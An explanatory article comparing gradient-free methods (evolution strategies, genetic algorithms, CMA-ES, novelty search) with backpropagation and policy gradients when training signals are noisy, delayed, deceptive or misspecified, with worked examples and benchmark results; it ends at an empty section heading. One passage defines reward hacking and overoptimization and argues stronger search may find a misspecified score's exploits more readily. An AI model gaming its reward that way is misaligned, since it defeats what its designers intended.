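# Gradient-free and gradient-based training when the training signal is imperfect

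## How the two kinds of training work, and how a training signal can be wrong

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the network good at a task, and there are two broad ways to do this. Gradient-based training calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the result, then adjusts all the parameters in the direction of improvement. Gradient-free search, also called zeroth-order or black-box optimization, uses only scores. It tries variations of the parameters, measures how well each one does, and keeps or moves towards those that did well.

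Most neural networks today are trained with gradient-based methods. Evolution strategies, a family of gradient-free methods, date from the 1960s, when Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the first ones. Interest revived in 2017, when a team at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train game-playing networks and simulated walkers. Researchers have since applied closely related methods to language models.

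Gradient-free and gradient-based training both increase a number that is rarely a perfect measure of what the designers want. The number may be noisy, arrive late, steer training in the wrong direction at first, or reward something nobody intended. Whether the choice of method matters in these cases depends on how the two methods work, which is more similar than you might expect from their names.

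### Backpropagation

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss or raise a reward. A loss measures error. For a language model, it is high when the model gave the correct next word a low probability. A reward measures success, such as the final score for a game-playing network. Flipping the sign turns one into the other, so f(θ) below is always a score to maximize, where θ is the list of all parameters.

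Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes how a loss changes with every parameter of a network, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. One training step runs as follows:

1. Feed a batch of examples through the network and store the intermediate results of every layer (the forward pass).
2. Compare the outputs with the correct answers to get the loss.
3. Work back from the loss, layer by layer, multiplying derivatives, until every parameter has its own slope (the backward pass).
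4. Move every parameter a small distance against its slope.

The gradient is the list of all the slopes. One backward pass computes the whole list, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a hundred billion, which is why the algorithm is so effective. Its drawback is mainly the memory it needs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training this way took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model, because training must store the activations, the gradients and, with the popular Adam optimizer, a history of past gradients. On a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, they could run a 30-billion-parameter model but train only a 2.7-billion-parameter one.

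Backpropagation also needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the parameters to the loss. Accuracy breaks this chain because it counts right answers, and a tiny change to a parameter usually doesn't change the count. A video game also breaks it, because the game returns a score but no formula for how the score would have changed if the player had pressed a button with slightly different probability.

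### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning is training from rewards for actions. The network is a policy: it takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI paper behind the revival, set out why backpropagation cannot run from the reward to the parameters. The actions may be discrete, and the trainer has no access to the rules by which the environment moves from one state to the next. Policy gradient methods get around this by making the actions random:

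1. Let the policy act, sampling each action from its probabilities.
2. Record the total reward R.
3. Use backpropagation to find the parameter change that would make the sampled actions more likely.
4. Step in that direction, by an amount proportional to R.

The gradient of the expected reward is E[R · ∇ log p(a; θ)], where p(a; θ) is the probability of the actions taken and E is the average over many tries. The basic version is called REINFORCE. TRPO and PPO, later methods in the same family, keep each update small.

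For example, suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between two buttons, each with probability one half at the start. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the usual logistic formula, raising the parameter increases the log-probability of "left" at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of "right" at the same rate. A round that ends in "left" gives an estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the slope of the expected reward, and a round that ends in "right" gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The average of these estimates, 0.25, is exactly the true slope.

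Policy-gradient methods use the reward as a plain number and do not differentiate it. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) points out that the main reinforcement learning methods compute gradients inside the network but do not differentiate through the reward function. Policy gradients and gradient-free search therefore both sample a flawed reward, and neither follows its exact slope.

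The samples can be very noisy, so practitioners often subtract a baseline, meaning a typical reward, from each reward. This doesn't change the average estimate. With a baseline of 0.5 in the button example, "left" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and "right" gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every round now gives the right answer. In real problems, a baseline doesn't remove all the noise. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. Practitioners reduce the variance by discounting distant rewards or by training a second network to predict future reward, but both methods can bias the estimate.

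### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES) puts the randomness into the parameters instead. The version that Salimans and colleagues used is short:

1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, each with one normally distributed entry per parameter.
2. For each one, run a network with parameters θ + σεᵢ through a whole episode and record its score Fᵢ.
3. Update θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, and start again.

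Here α is the learning rate and σ is the noise scale, the standard deviation of the random changes. Vectors that scored well pull θ towards them. The quantity that this procedure improves is the smoothed objective

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

the average score of a cloud of networks centred on θ. Its gradient is E[f(θ + σε) · ε]/σ, an expression that contains no derivative of f. The score can therefore have jumps and flat stretches, because J is a blurred copy of f and the blur smooths them out.

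Salimans and colleagues refined the method by always trying each ε together with its negative, −ε. They also replaced raw scores with ranks, so that one extreme score could not dominate an update. Finally, they gave all processors the same random seeds, so each processor could reconstruct the noise vectors and had to send the others only a single number per episode.

One step by hand shows how the update works. Let f(x) = −(x − 3)², a hill with its top at x = 3. Start at θ = 0 with σ = 0.5, and use the mirrored pair ε = +1 and ε = −1. The two scores are

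f(0.5) = −6.25 and f(−0.5) = −12.25,

and the update formula gives

[f(0.5) − f(−0.5)] / (2 × 0.5) = 6.

Calculus gives the same slope, −2(0 − 3) = 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves from 0 to 0.6. Averaging the two paired draws makes the estimate correct. The draw ε = +1 alone would have given −12.5, which points downhill, and ε = −1 alone would have given 24.5.

On this hill, ES has no advantage over ordinary gradient ascent. Blurring a parabola merely lowers it by a constant, J(θ) = −(θ − 3)² − σ², so both methods climb the same slope. Now replace the hill with a reward of 1 for any x above 0.3 and 0 for anything below. The slope at θ = 0 is zero, as it is everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Gradient ascent on f itself would never move. The same mirrored pair gives f(0.5) = 1 and f(−0.5) = 0, and therefore an estimate of (1 − 0)/(2 × 0.5) = 1, which sends θ to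 the right. (With normally distributed draws in place of this one pair, the average estimate is about 0.67.)

Whether this works depends on the noise scale. With σ = 0.1, the pair lands at 0.1 and −0.1, both scores are 0, and so is the estimate. Only about one normally distributed draw in 740 would cross the threshold. A policy gradient would also receive a signal from this reward if its random actions sometimes crossed 0.3, because it does not need to differentiate the reward itself, which fails on a step function.

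### Genetic algorithms and CMA-ES

A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps the best candidates in a population and mutates them. In the simple version used by Such and colleagues, each generation starts with N scored networks, and the top T become parents. The program creates each of the next N − 1 networks by picking a parent at random and adding normally distributed noise to its parameters. The Nth is an unaltered copy of the best network so far, a practice called elitism. Many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents, but this one does not. With a population of 1,000, it trained networks with more than four million parameters.

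A GA discards low-scoring networks, whereas ES averages all its candidates into a direction for the next update, which moves away from the low-scoring ones. For this reason, Such and colleagues call ES gradient-based and reserve "gradient-free" for the GA. This is mathematically fair, since ES does estimate a gradient. But the wider literature on zeroth-order optimization classifies methods by whether they use exact gradients, and by that criterion ES is gradient-free.

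CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns the shape of its own noise. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the loop:

1. Draw a set of candidates from a normal distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, which sets how far the candidates spread in each direction.
2. Rank them, and make the new mean a weighted average of the best ones.
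3. Stretch C along the directions in which recent steps succeeded.
4. Increase σ if successive moves of the mean point the same way, and decrease it if they cancel out.

The search uses only the ranking of the scores, so changing them without changing their order has no effect. Hansen acknowledges that the rule for σ fails to find near-optimal step sizes when the scores are very noisy. The rule stops the population from contracting too early, but the search can still end in a local optimum, a point that scores better than all nearby points but worse than the best point elsewhere. Larger populations help prevent this. CMA-ES is also limited by the size of C, which would have about eight trillion distinct entries for the four-million-parameter networks above. In practice, the method has done best on problems with few or moderately many parameters.

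### What the phrase "gradient-free" runs together

The contrast between gradient-free and gradient-based training can refer to any of three differences: whether the method uses backpropagation, whether it adds noise to the parameters or to the actions, and whether it improves a single parameter setting or a distribution of settings. These differences do not always occur together.

| Method | Backpropagation | Where the noise goes | What training improves |
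|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on a loss | Yes | Nowhere, apart from the choice of examples | One setting |
| Policy gradient | Yes, through the policy but not the reward | Actions | One setting, averaged over its random actions |
| Finite differences | No | Parameters, in tiny amounts | One setting |
| Evolution strategy | No | Parameters | The average over a cloud of fixed width |
| CMA-ES | No | Parameters | A cloud whose width and shape also change |
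| Genetic algorithm | No | Parameters | Individual settings, kept or dropped one at a time |

Finite differences, in the third row, is the textbook way to measure a slope. It changes the parameters by a tiny amount and measures how much the score changes. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that ES differs from this method in an important way, even though the code for the two is almost identical. Finite differences is used to increase f(θ), the score of one network, while ES increases J(θ), the average score of networks drawn from the cloud. Because σ is fixed, ES cannot shrink the cloud to fit inside a narrow region of high scores. How much this affects the outcome depends on σ and the shape of f, and the difference between the methods disappears as σ approaches zero.

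So a result for one gradient-free method does not necessarily hold for another. MeZO, the method Malladi and colleagues use for language models, applies the same mirrored formula as the hand-worked step, but they present it as a low-memory estimate of the ordinary gradient. MeZO may have few of whatever advantages a wide cloud brings.

ES is itself an unusual kind of policy gradient, which further blurs the boundary between the families. The policy acts only once, by drawing an entire parameter vector x from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, and its reward is f(x). The expected reward is then E[f(θ + σε)], which is J(θ). The gradient of the log-probability of x with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Substituting this into the REINFORCE formula gives E[f(θ + σε) · ε]/σ, the ES gradient from above.

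*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, proves this equivalence. It also shows that the unperturbed score f(θ), which zeroth-order methods usually subtract from each perturbed score, acts as a REINFORCE baseline. With suitable weights, the result extends to noise drawn from a sphere or along single coordinates, up to a scaling factor.

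Qiu and colleagues call the connection previously unrecognized, which is too strong. Salimans and colleagues had derived their update in the same way as REINFORCE eight years earlier, and Lehman and colleagues had described ES as a policy gradient in parameter space. Qiu and colleagues' account of the baseline, and the noise-reduction techniques they build on it, are more original.

Despite this equivalence, the methods differ in practice. An ordinary policy gradient uses backpropagation to compute how each parameter affected the probability of each action, while ES has only one number per episode for all parameters together. But the equivalence does mean that if ES handles a flawed reward better, the cause must be where the noise is added and how large it is, the averaging, or how far training went, and not simply that ES "follows no gradient".

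### Why the cost should grow with the number of parameters

A mirrored pair of evaluations measures the slope in one random direction. A network with d parameters has d independent directions, so one pair leaves nearly all of the gradient unknown. The estimate is right on average, but its squared length averages roughly d times that of the true gradient, and almost all of the excess is noise in useless directions. Compensating for this noise requires a lower learning rate, which slows progress.

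In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) calculate how much slower gradient-free methods are on convex problems, in which the loss has the shape of a single bowl. After k steps, the error of a standard stochastic gradient method shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With pairs of function values in place of gradients, the error shrinks in proportion to √d/√k, so the gradient-free method needs about d times as many steps to reach the same error. Duchi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies on such pairs can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor or, in some settings, a logarithmic one.

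The d in the formula is a worst case. If it always applied, gradient-free training would be ruled out for any large network, since a model with a billion parameters would need a billion times as many steps. Salimans and colleagues give a counterexample in which they duplicate every input feature of a linear model. This doubles the number of parameters but leaves the problem exactly as hard, and ES behaves identically once the noise scale and the learning rate are halved. They argue that the difficulty depends on the intrinsic dimension of the problem, and in their Atari experiments larger networks did slightly better on average than smaller ones.

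Malladi and colleagues make a similar argument for language models. If pre-training has left a loss surface that curves appreciably in only a few directions, the number of extra steps that gradient-free training needs should depend on that smaller number, the local effective rank, rather than on the number of parameters. Their experiments are consistent with this, since they gave MeZO 20,000 steps and Adam 625 on a 13-billion-parameter model, a ratio of only 32. However, the experimenters chose these step counts, which don't measure how long each method took to reach the same accuracy. MeZO also worked only when a text prompt made the new task resemble pre-training. The argument therefore supports gradient-free fine-tuning of a model that is already capable, but gives much less support for training one from scratch.

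### Four ways for a signal to be imperfect

So far f has been whatever the designers chose to measure. It can fall short in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

A noisy signal is right on average, but each measurement has a random error, like a bathroom scale that is off by up to a kilo each time. Averaging many measurements reduces the error, and ES does this by design. A method that keeps only the top scorer is more vulnerable to noise, because the top scorer is often the luckiest. To reduce this risk, Such and colleagues tested the ten best networks of each generation on 30 more episodes before choosing the best one.

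Other signals are accurate but sparse or delayed. A single score at the end of an episode measures how well the episode went, but not which actions helped. ES uses only an episode's total score, so the timing of rewards within the episode doesn't affect it, whereas long delays increase the variance of a policy gradient. ES still needs some perturbed networks to score better than others. If they all score zero, as in the step example with σ = 0.1, the scores provide no information about how to change the parameters.

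With a deceptive objective, local improvements lead away from the solution. A driver who wants to reach a house across a river, and always takes the road that brings the house closer, ends up on the opposite bank. The driver is then at a local optimum, because reaching the bridge a few kilometres back means first driving away from the house. Such and colleagues note that local optima seldom trouble deep networks in supervised learning but remain a problem in reinforcement learning, because a reward can encourage actions that keep an agent from discovering the best behaviour.

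The remaining kind is the misspecified signal, which a learner can exploit. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour, some will soon hang up on difficult customers. The number of calls is the proxy objective, which is the score that training optimizes, and customer satisfaction is the true objective, which is what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy by exploiting its errors instead of doing the intended task. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls.

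A more powerful search helps when the score is only noisy, late or deceptive, because the best achievable result is still the one the designers want. But if the score is misspecified, the best achievable result by that score may be a mistake, and a more powerful search is more likely to find it. Evidence that a method gets out of dead ends therefore doesn't show that it is safe with an exploitable score, and may even suggest that it is less safe.

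## A maze in which the score leads to a dead end

A simulated robot in a maze is the classic example of a deceptive objective. Lehman and Stanley used this setup in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) to test whether evolution would reach a goal more often if selection were not based on it. They had introduced the idea in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008).

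The robot has a fixed time to get from one point to another in a two-dimensional maze. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors give the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into two commands, one for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. The task is to find a network that can steer the robot through the maze, which is harder than finding a route on a map.

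Researchers in evolutionary computation call the score of a candidate its fitness. Here the fitness is

f = b − d,

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot to the goal when time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The highest possible score is in the right place, because no robot can beat one that stops on the goal. The trouble lies on the way there. In the harder of the two mazes that Lehman and Stanley built, several dead ends run towards the goal and stop at a wall. A robot at the end of one scores well, and the route that does reach the goal first passes through places with much lower scores.

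Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a genetic algorithm that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed in 2002. NEAT changes a network's structure as well as its parameters. It starts with a population of very small networks, and mutations can add a connection or insert a neuron. Each addition gets an identifying number so the program can line up matching parts when it combines two parents. Networks with similar structures form a species and compete mainly with each other, which gives a new structure time to adjust before it competes with established ones.

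NEAT solved the hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs when fitness was closeness to the goal (a later passage of the paper gives the number as four). When Lehman and Stanley gave every robot a random fitness instead, 4 of 40 runs succeeded. Rewarding closeness to the goal therefore worked no better than random fitness, even though NEAT's species already protect some diversity in the population.

### Selecting for novelty

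Novelty search replaces the fitness with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. The designers must first decide what counts as behaviour, and for the maze Lehman and Stanley chose the position in which the robot ends. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run each robot for the full time and record where it stops.
2. Measure the squared distance from that point to the stopping points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots.
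3. Average the k smallest of these distances (k was 15). The result is the novelty score, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot's behaviour to the archive.
5. Breed the next robots from those with the highest novelty, and stop when one of them reaches the goal.

For example, suppose k is 2. One robot stops in a crowded dead end, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Another stops in an empty corridor, 20 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is (400 + 900)/2 = 650. The second robot will have offspring, however far it is from the goal. Once enough robots have stopped in that corridor, novelty there falls too, and selection favours robots that get beyond it. The archive records places the population has left, which makes the search less likely to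 return to them.

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 robot trials on average. In an easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials and fitness-based search about 56,000. Both methods used NEAT with identical settings and scored each robot only on its final position, so the difference must come from what they selected for.

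Novelty search still needs a person to choose a description of behaviour that separates the useful intermediate steps from one another. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot by its fitness value, so that two robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical even if they stood in opposite parts of the maze. The success rate fell to 11 runs in 40.

Mazes might suit novelty search unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the fitness was distance travelled. Early attempts at a stepping rhythm usually end in a fall, so a score based on distance tends to eliminate them. The gain from novelty search was smaller than in the maze, and its results varied widely from run to run.

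### The same maze with gradient-based agents

These experiments compared versions of a single evolutionary algorithm. Such and colleagues rebuilt the hard maze for their four-million-parameter networks and included agents trained with backpropagation. The original maze had required only a few dozen connections. The network received an 84-by-84-pixel picture of the maze from above instead of distance readings. Behaviour was again defined as the agent's final position.

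The two gradient-based agents were DQN, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. Both received a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal, as is usual for such methods. These rewards gave the agents more information than a single final score, but favoured dead ends just as strongly, because they add up to the total progress towards the goal.

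| Method | Uses backpropagation | What it pursued | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with novelty | No | New final positions | The goal |
| Genetic algorithm | No | Closeness to the goal | The main dead end |
| Evolution strategy | No | Closeness to the goal | Near an earlier trap in 8 of 10 runs, the main dead end in the other 2 |
| DQN | Yes | Progress at each step | The main dead end |
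| A2C | Yes | Progress at each step | Stuck in another part of the maze |

Every method that rewarded closeness to the goal failed, with or without backpropagation. A genetic algorithm can jump over a small dip in the score, but it discards robots that score badly for many generations in a row, and evolution has to pass through such robots to solve this maze. The same genetic algorithm got stuck or reached the goal depending on what it selected for, so this case doesn't show that evolution escapes local optima in general.

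ES did worse than the plain genetic algorithm and failed for a different reason. In most runs it never reached the main dead end, because it could not reliably get through a narrow corridor. Such and colleagues attribute this to ES maximizing the average score of a cloud of perturbed networks. If most of these networks hit the walls, the average falls as the cloud moves into the corridor, even when the best network would get further. The wide cloud that lets ES cross a flat stretch in a toy landscape was a handicap here, at least with the settings they used.

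### Adding novelty to an evolution strategy

Novelty can also be used with ES instead of a genetic algorithm. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) replaced each perturbed network's score with its novelty in the ES update, so that the parameters move in the direction that makes behaviour more unusual on average. They kept several networks with a shared archive and chose which one to update at random, favouring the more novel ones. They also tested two mixtures of novelty and reward. NSR-ES weights them equally. NSRA-ES starts with reward alone, shifts weight to novelty whenever the best reward has stopped rising, and shifts it back when progress resumes.

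In the test, a simulated humanoid had to learn to walk, either on open ground or with a three-sided enclosure in front of it. With the enclosure, the reward was distance travelled forwards, so a humanoid that walked straight ahead ended up trapped. The table gives the median reward over ten runs. The two columns use different rewards, so only numbers within the same column are comparable.

| What the update followed | Open ground | With the trap |
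|---|---|---|
| Reward only (ES) | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| Novelty only (NS-ES) | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| Equal mixture (NSR-ES) | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive mixture (NSRA-ES) | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with plain ES walked into the trap in every run. On open ground, where the reward wasn't deceptive, novelty reduced performance, and only the adaptive mixture avoided a significant drop. But the gains in the trap may not be due to novelty alone, because the three novelty versions each kept five networks while plain ES had one, and Conti and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

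The adaptive version, NSRA-ES, can also get stuck if it adjusts its weighting too rarely. In the Atari game Seaquest, plain ES learned to sit at the bottom of the sea and shoot fish without ever coming up for air, and scored 960. NSR-ES learned to surface and scored about 2,330. NSRA-ES stayed at 960 until Conti and colleagues had it adjust its weighting every 10 generations instead of every 50.

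### Gradient-based agents that explore

DQN and A2C had no special incentive to explore in the image maze, while the successful genetic algorithm was rewarded only for exploring. Such and colleagues acknowledge that added exploration techniques might help the gradient-based agents do as well. One common technique is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that the agent has rarely visited. Neither they nor Conti and colleagues tested gradient-based agents with such a bonus in a maze or with the humanoid trap.

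The nearest comparison is on 12 Atari games, where Conti and colleagues set their results beside published scores for A3C+, a policy-gradient method with an exploration bonus, and Noisy DQN, which explores by adding noise to the network's parameters. By the scores in the paper, A3C+ and Noisy DQN each beat every version of ES on the same five games, and the best ES version beat both of them on the other seven. Conti and colleagues write that A3C+ and Noisy DQN outperform all the ES versions on only two and three games respectively, but those counts include only the games on which each had the best score of any method.

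This is closer to a draw than a win for novelty, and the conditions were unequal. The ES versions trained on about two billion frames, ten times as many as the gradient-based agents. They also measured novelty from the game's memory, which directly records things like enemy positions. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, every ES version scored zero, while A3C+ scored 142.5. In Seaquest, ordinary DQN scored 4,163 with no added exploration method, well above the best ES version, so a game that traps one method won't necessarily trap another.

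Conti and colleagues give a reason to explore with a population. In a thought experiment that they did not test, they describe a maze with four corridors, which require swimming, climbing, walking on sand and walking on ice. A single network that learns to swim may forget how to climb, whereas a population can contain a specialist for each corridor. They also expect novelty search to be relatively straightforward to combine with policy gradients, in which case its benefits would not be confined to gradient-free methods.

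### When there are too many ways to be new

An obvious objection to novelty search is that it will fail to find the goal if there are endless ways to behave differently. Lehman and Stanley tested this in two ways and got opposite results.

They first removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for fitness-based search. In the closed maze, a robot could reach a new place only by getting better at avoiding walls. The novelty score is itself a proxy for progress in skill, and in the open maze robots could raise it without becoming more skilled, by leaving at a slightly different angle.

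In the second test, Lehman and Stanley kept the walls but described behaviour by the robot's position at 200 points in each run, which gives 400 numbers instead of two. This allows a vast range of behaviours, yet novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. Their explanation is that NEAT starts with simple networks, so it produces simple behaviours before chaotic ones. They did not test this by repeating the experiment without NEAT's gradual growth. They do report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the original maze result in 2009 with networks that started from random structures, so gradual growth doesn't seem necessary when behaviour is described only by the final position.

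The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to whether novelty search will fail. It matters more whether a network can easily produce new behaviour without learning anything useful. Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to struggle with tasks such as classifying patterns, where no walls or laws of physics limit what a network can do.

### Quality-diversity search

Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity search addresses this by looking for a collection of solutions that behave differently and each perform well. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes two main approaches. The first divides the space of behaviours into cells and searches for the best solution in each. In the maze, a robot in a dead end would compete only with others that stopped nearby, and could not displace a lower-scoring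 robot in the corridor that leads to the goal. The second approach makes each candidate compete on quality with those that behave most like it, without dividing the space into cells.

Recent work has mainly reduced how much designers must specify in advance. A grid needs limits and a cell size, and novelty search as described above needs a distance threshold for its archive. Dominated Novelty Search, which Ryan Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues published in 2025, instead adjusts each candidate's fitness according to the other candidates present. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, this removes the need for preset bounds and fixed distance thresholds. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) also deals with behaviour spaces without fixed limits. AutoQD, a 2025 method cited in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*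 (2025), is meant to discover diverse behaviours automatically.

These methods would make it easier to set up a search in the maze without outer walls, but the search could still fail. Even an algorithm that needs no preset limits can fill its collection with robots that have wandered off in slightly different directions.

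## Simulated robots and Atari games: evolution strategies against policy gradients

Lehman and Stanley designed their hard maze to mislead, but researchers more often compare training methods on tasks without that purpose, such as simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that an evolution strategy could compete with policy gradients on these tasks, and Such and colleagues soon showed the same for a genetic algorithm. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because both teams compared against the algorithms of the time, but the explanations for them are still useful. Some concern how well each method handles long episodes, and others the kind of network it tends to find.

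### The benchmark results of 2017

The robots were simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and their tasks ranged from balancing a pole to walking on two legs. Salimans and colleagues trained the same small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, using both ES and the policy-gradient method TRPO. They ran TRPO for five million time steps, then measured how many steps ES needed to reach the same score, averaging over six runs.

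| Task | Score to reach | TRPO steps (millions) | ES steps (millions) | ES steps ÷ TRPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 128 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,386 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,104 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 3,403 | 4.6 | 31.6 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 3,830 | 4.8 | 37.9 | 7.88 |

ES matched TRPO on all six tasks, but it needed seven to eight times as much data for hopping and walking. On those two tasks, it reached a quarter of TRPO's score with about half as much data as TRPO needed, and fell behind only later.

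The main advantage of evolution strategies (ES) was speed on many processors. With ES, a simulated 3D humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Policy-gradient methods needed about a day. Some of the ES humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues say never happens with TRPO. They take this as a sign that ES explores differently, but they don't report how many humanoids walked this way.

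For the Atari games, the network saw only the pixels on the screen. ES scored higher than A3C, a policy-gradient method that plays many copies of a game in parallel, on 23 of 51 games and lower on 28. ES trained on a billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million, but both needed about the same amount of computation because ES does not backpropagate or train a second network to predict reward. With 720 cores, ES took about an hour per game.

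The A3C scores came from one day of training, and longer training could raise them a lot. On Asterix, A3C scored 6,723 after one day, while Such and colleagues list 22,140 for a run of about four days.

ES was also unreliable without changes to the network's design. With the standard Atari network, random changes to the parameters often produced a player that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of images. This made the network more sensitive to small differences between screens, so the perturbed players took a wider range of actions.

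Such and colleagues then used their genetic algorithm to train four-million-parameter networks on 13 Atari games, nine of which they chose because ES had done especially well or badly on them. The table gives the resources and scores for six of the games. Random search, in the fifth column, generates networks at random and keeps the best.

| | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
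| Frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours | 1 or 4 hours |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |

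(The one-hour times are for 720 cores, and the four-hour times are for one powerful desktop computer.)

Of the 13 games, A3C had the best score on four, and DQN, ES and the genetic algorithm had the best score on three each. The comparison is rough because DQN was trained on a fifth as many frames as the others, and A3C was tested from positions taken from human play, which is harder than the random starts used for the rest.

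Random search did surprisingly well, beating DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. On Frostbite, where a player must jump between ice floes to build an igloo and then enter it, less than an hour of random search produced a network with a median score of 3,170 over 200 new starts. Such and colleagues infer that, for some games, good networks are common near the usual starting parameters, and that gradient-based methods fail to find them because of problems like noisy estimates or local optima. A high score on one of these games is therefore weak evidence that evolution is good at searching. The genetic algorithm did improve on random search, scoring higher on all 13 games and significantly higher on nine.

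It was less successful on the humanoid, where it took about 15 times as long as ES to reach a slightly worse result. Such and colleagues could not explain why.

### Why long episodes are harder for policy gradients

A policy gradient and ES both estimate a slope by multiplying a reward by a direction. For a policy gradient, the direction is a sum with one term for each of the T actions in the episode:

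∇ log p(a; θ) = ∇ log p(a₁; θ) + … + ∇ log p(a_T; θ).

For ES, the direction is ε/σ, which comes from a single random draw at the start of the episode.

Salimans and colleagues compare the variances of these estimates for a hard problem, in which no single action has much influence on the total reward. With a good baseline, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the direction. If the terms in the policy-gradient sum are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the variance of the sum grows in proportion to T, while the variance of ε/σ does not depend on T.

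The two-button policy from the first section shows the size of the effect. Each press contributes +0.5 or −0.5 to the direction, a variance of 0.25, so the total variance is 25 after 100 presses and 250 after 1,000. With σ = 0.5, the variance for ES is 1/σ² = 4, however many presses there are. If the two methods produce an equal spread of rewards, the policy gradient is less noisy for episodes of fewer than 16 presses and noisier for episodes of more than 16. However, this example has only one parameter. ES draws separate noise for every parameter, so a larger network can cancel its advantage in long episodes.

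When rewards soon follow the actions that caused them, a policy gradient algorithm can credit each action with only the next few rewards, which effectively reduces T. This common shortcut fails when the only reward comes at the end. ES does not use the shortcut, so delayed rewards do not hurt ES.

Salimans and colleagues tested a related prediction on the Atari game Pong. Atari agents usually choose an action once every few frames and repeat it in between. Choosing on every frame instead of every fourth quadruples the number of decisions in an episode. ES learned about equally fast at all four intervals they tried, converging after around 100 updates each time. They did not run a policy gradient in the same test.

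Such and colleagues offer another hypothesis for why parameter noise succeeds, though they did not test it separately. A perturbed network makes the same choice each time it meets the same situation. Suppose a player has to move left 20 times in a row to find a reward. If it chooses left or right at random each time, it will succeed about once in a million episodes. A small change to the parameters might make it prefer left everywhere, and it would then succeed in its first episode.

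### Parameter noise against action noise

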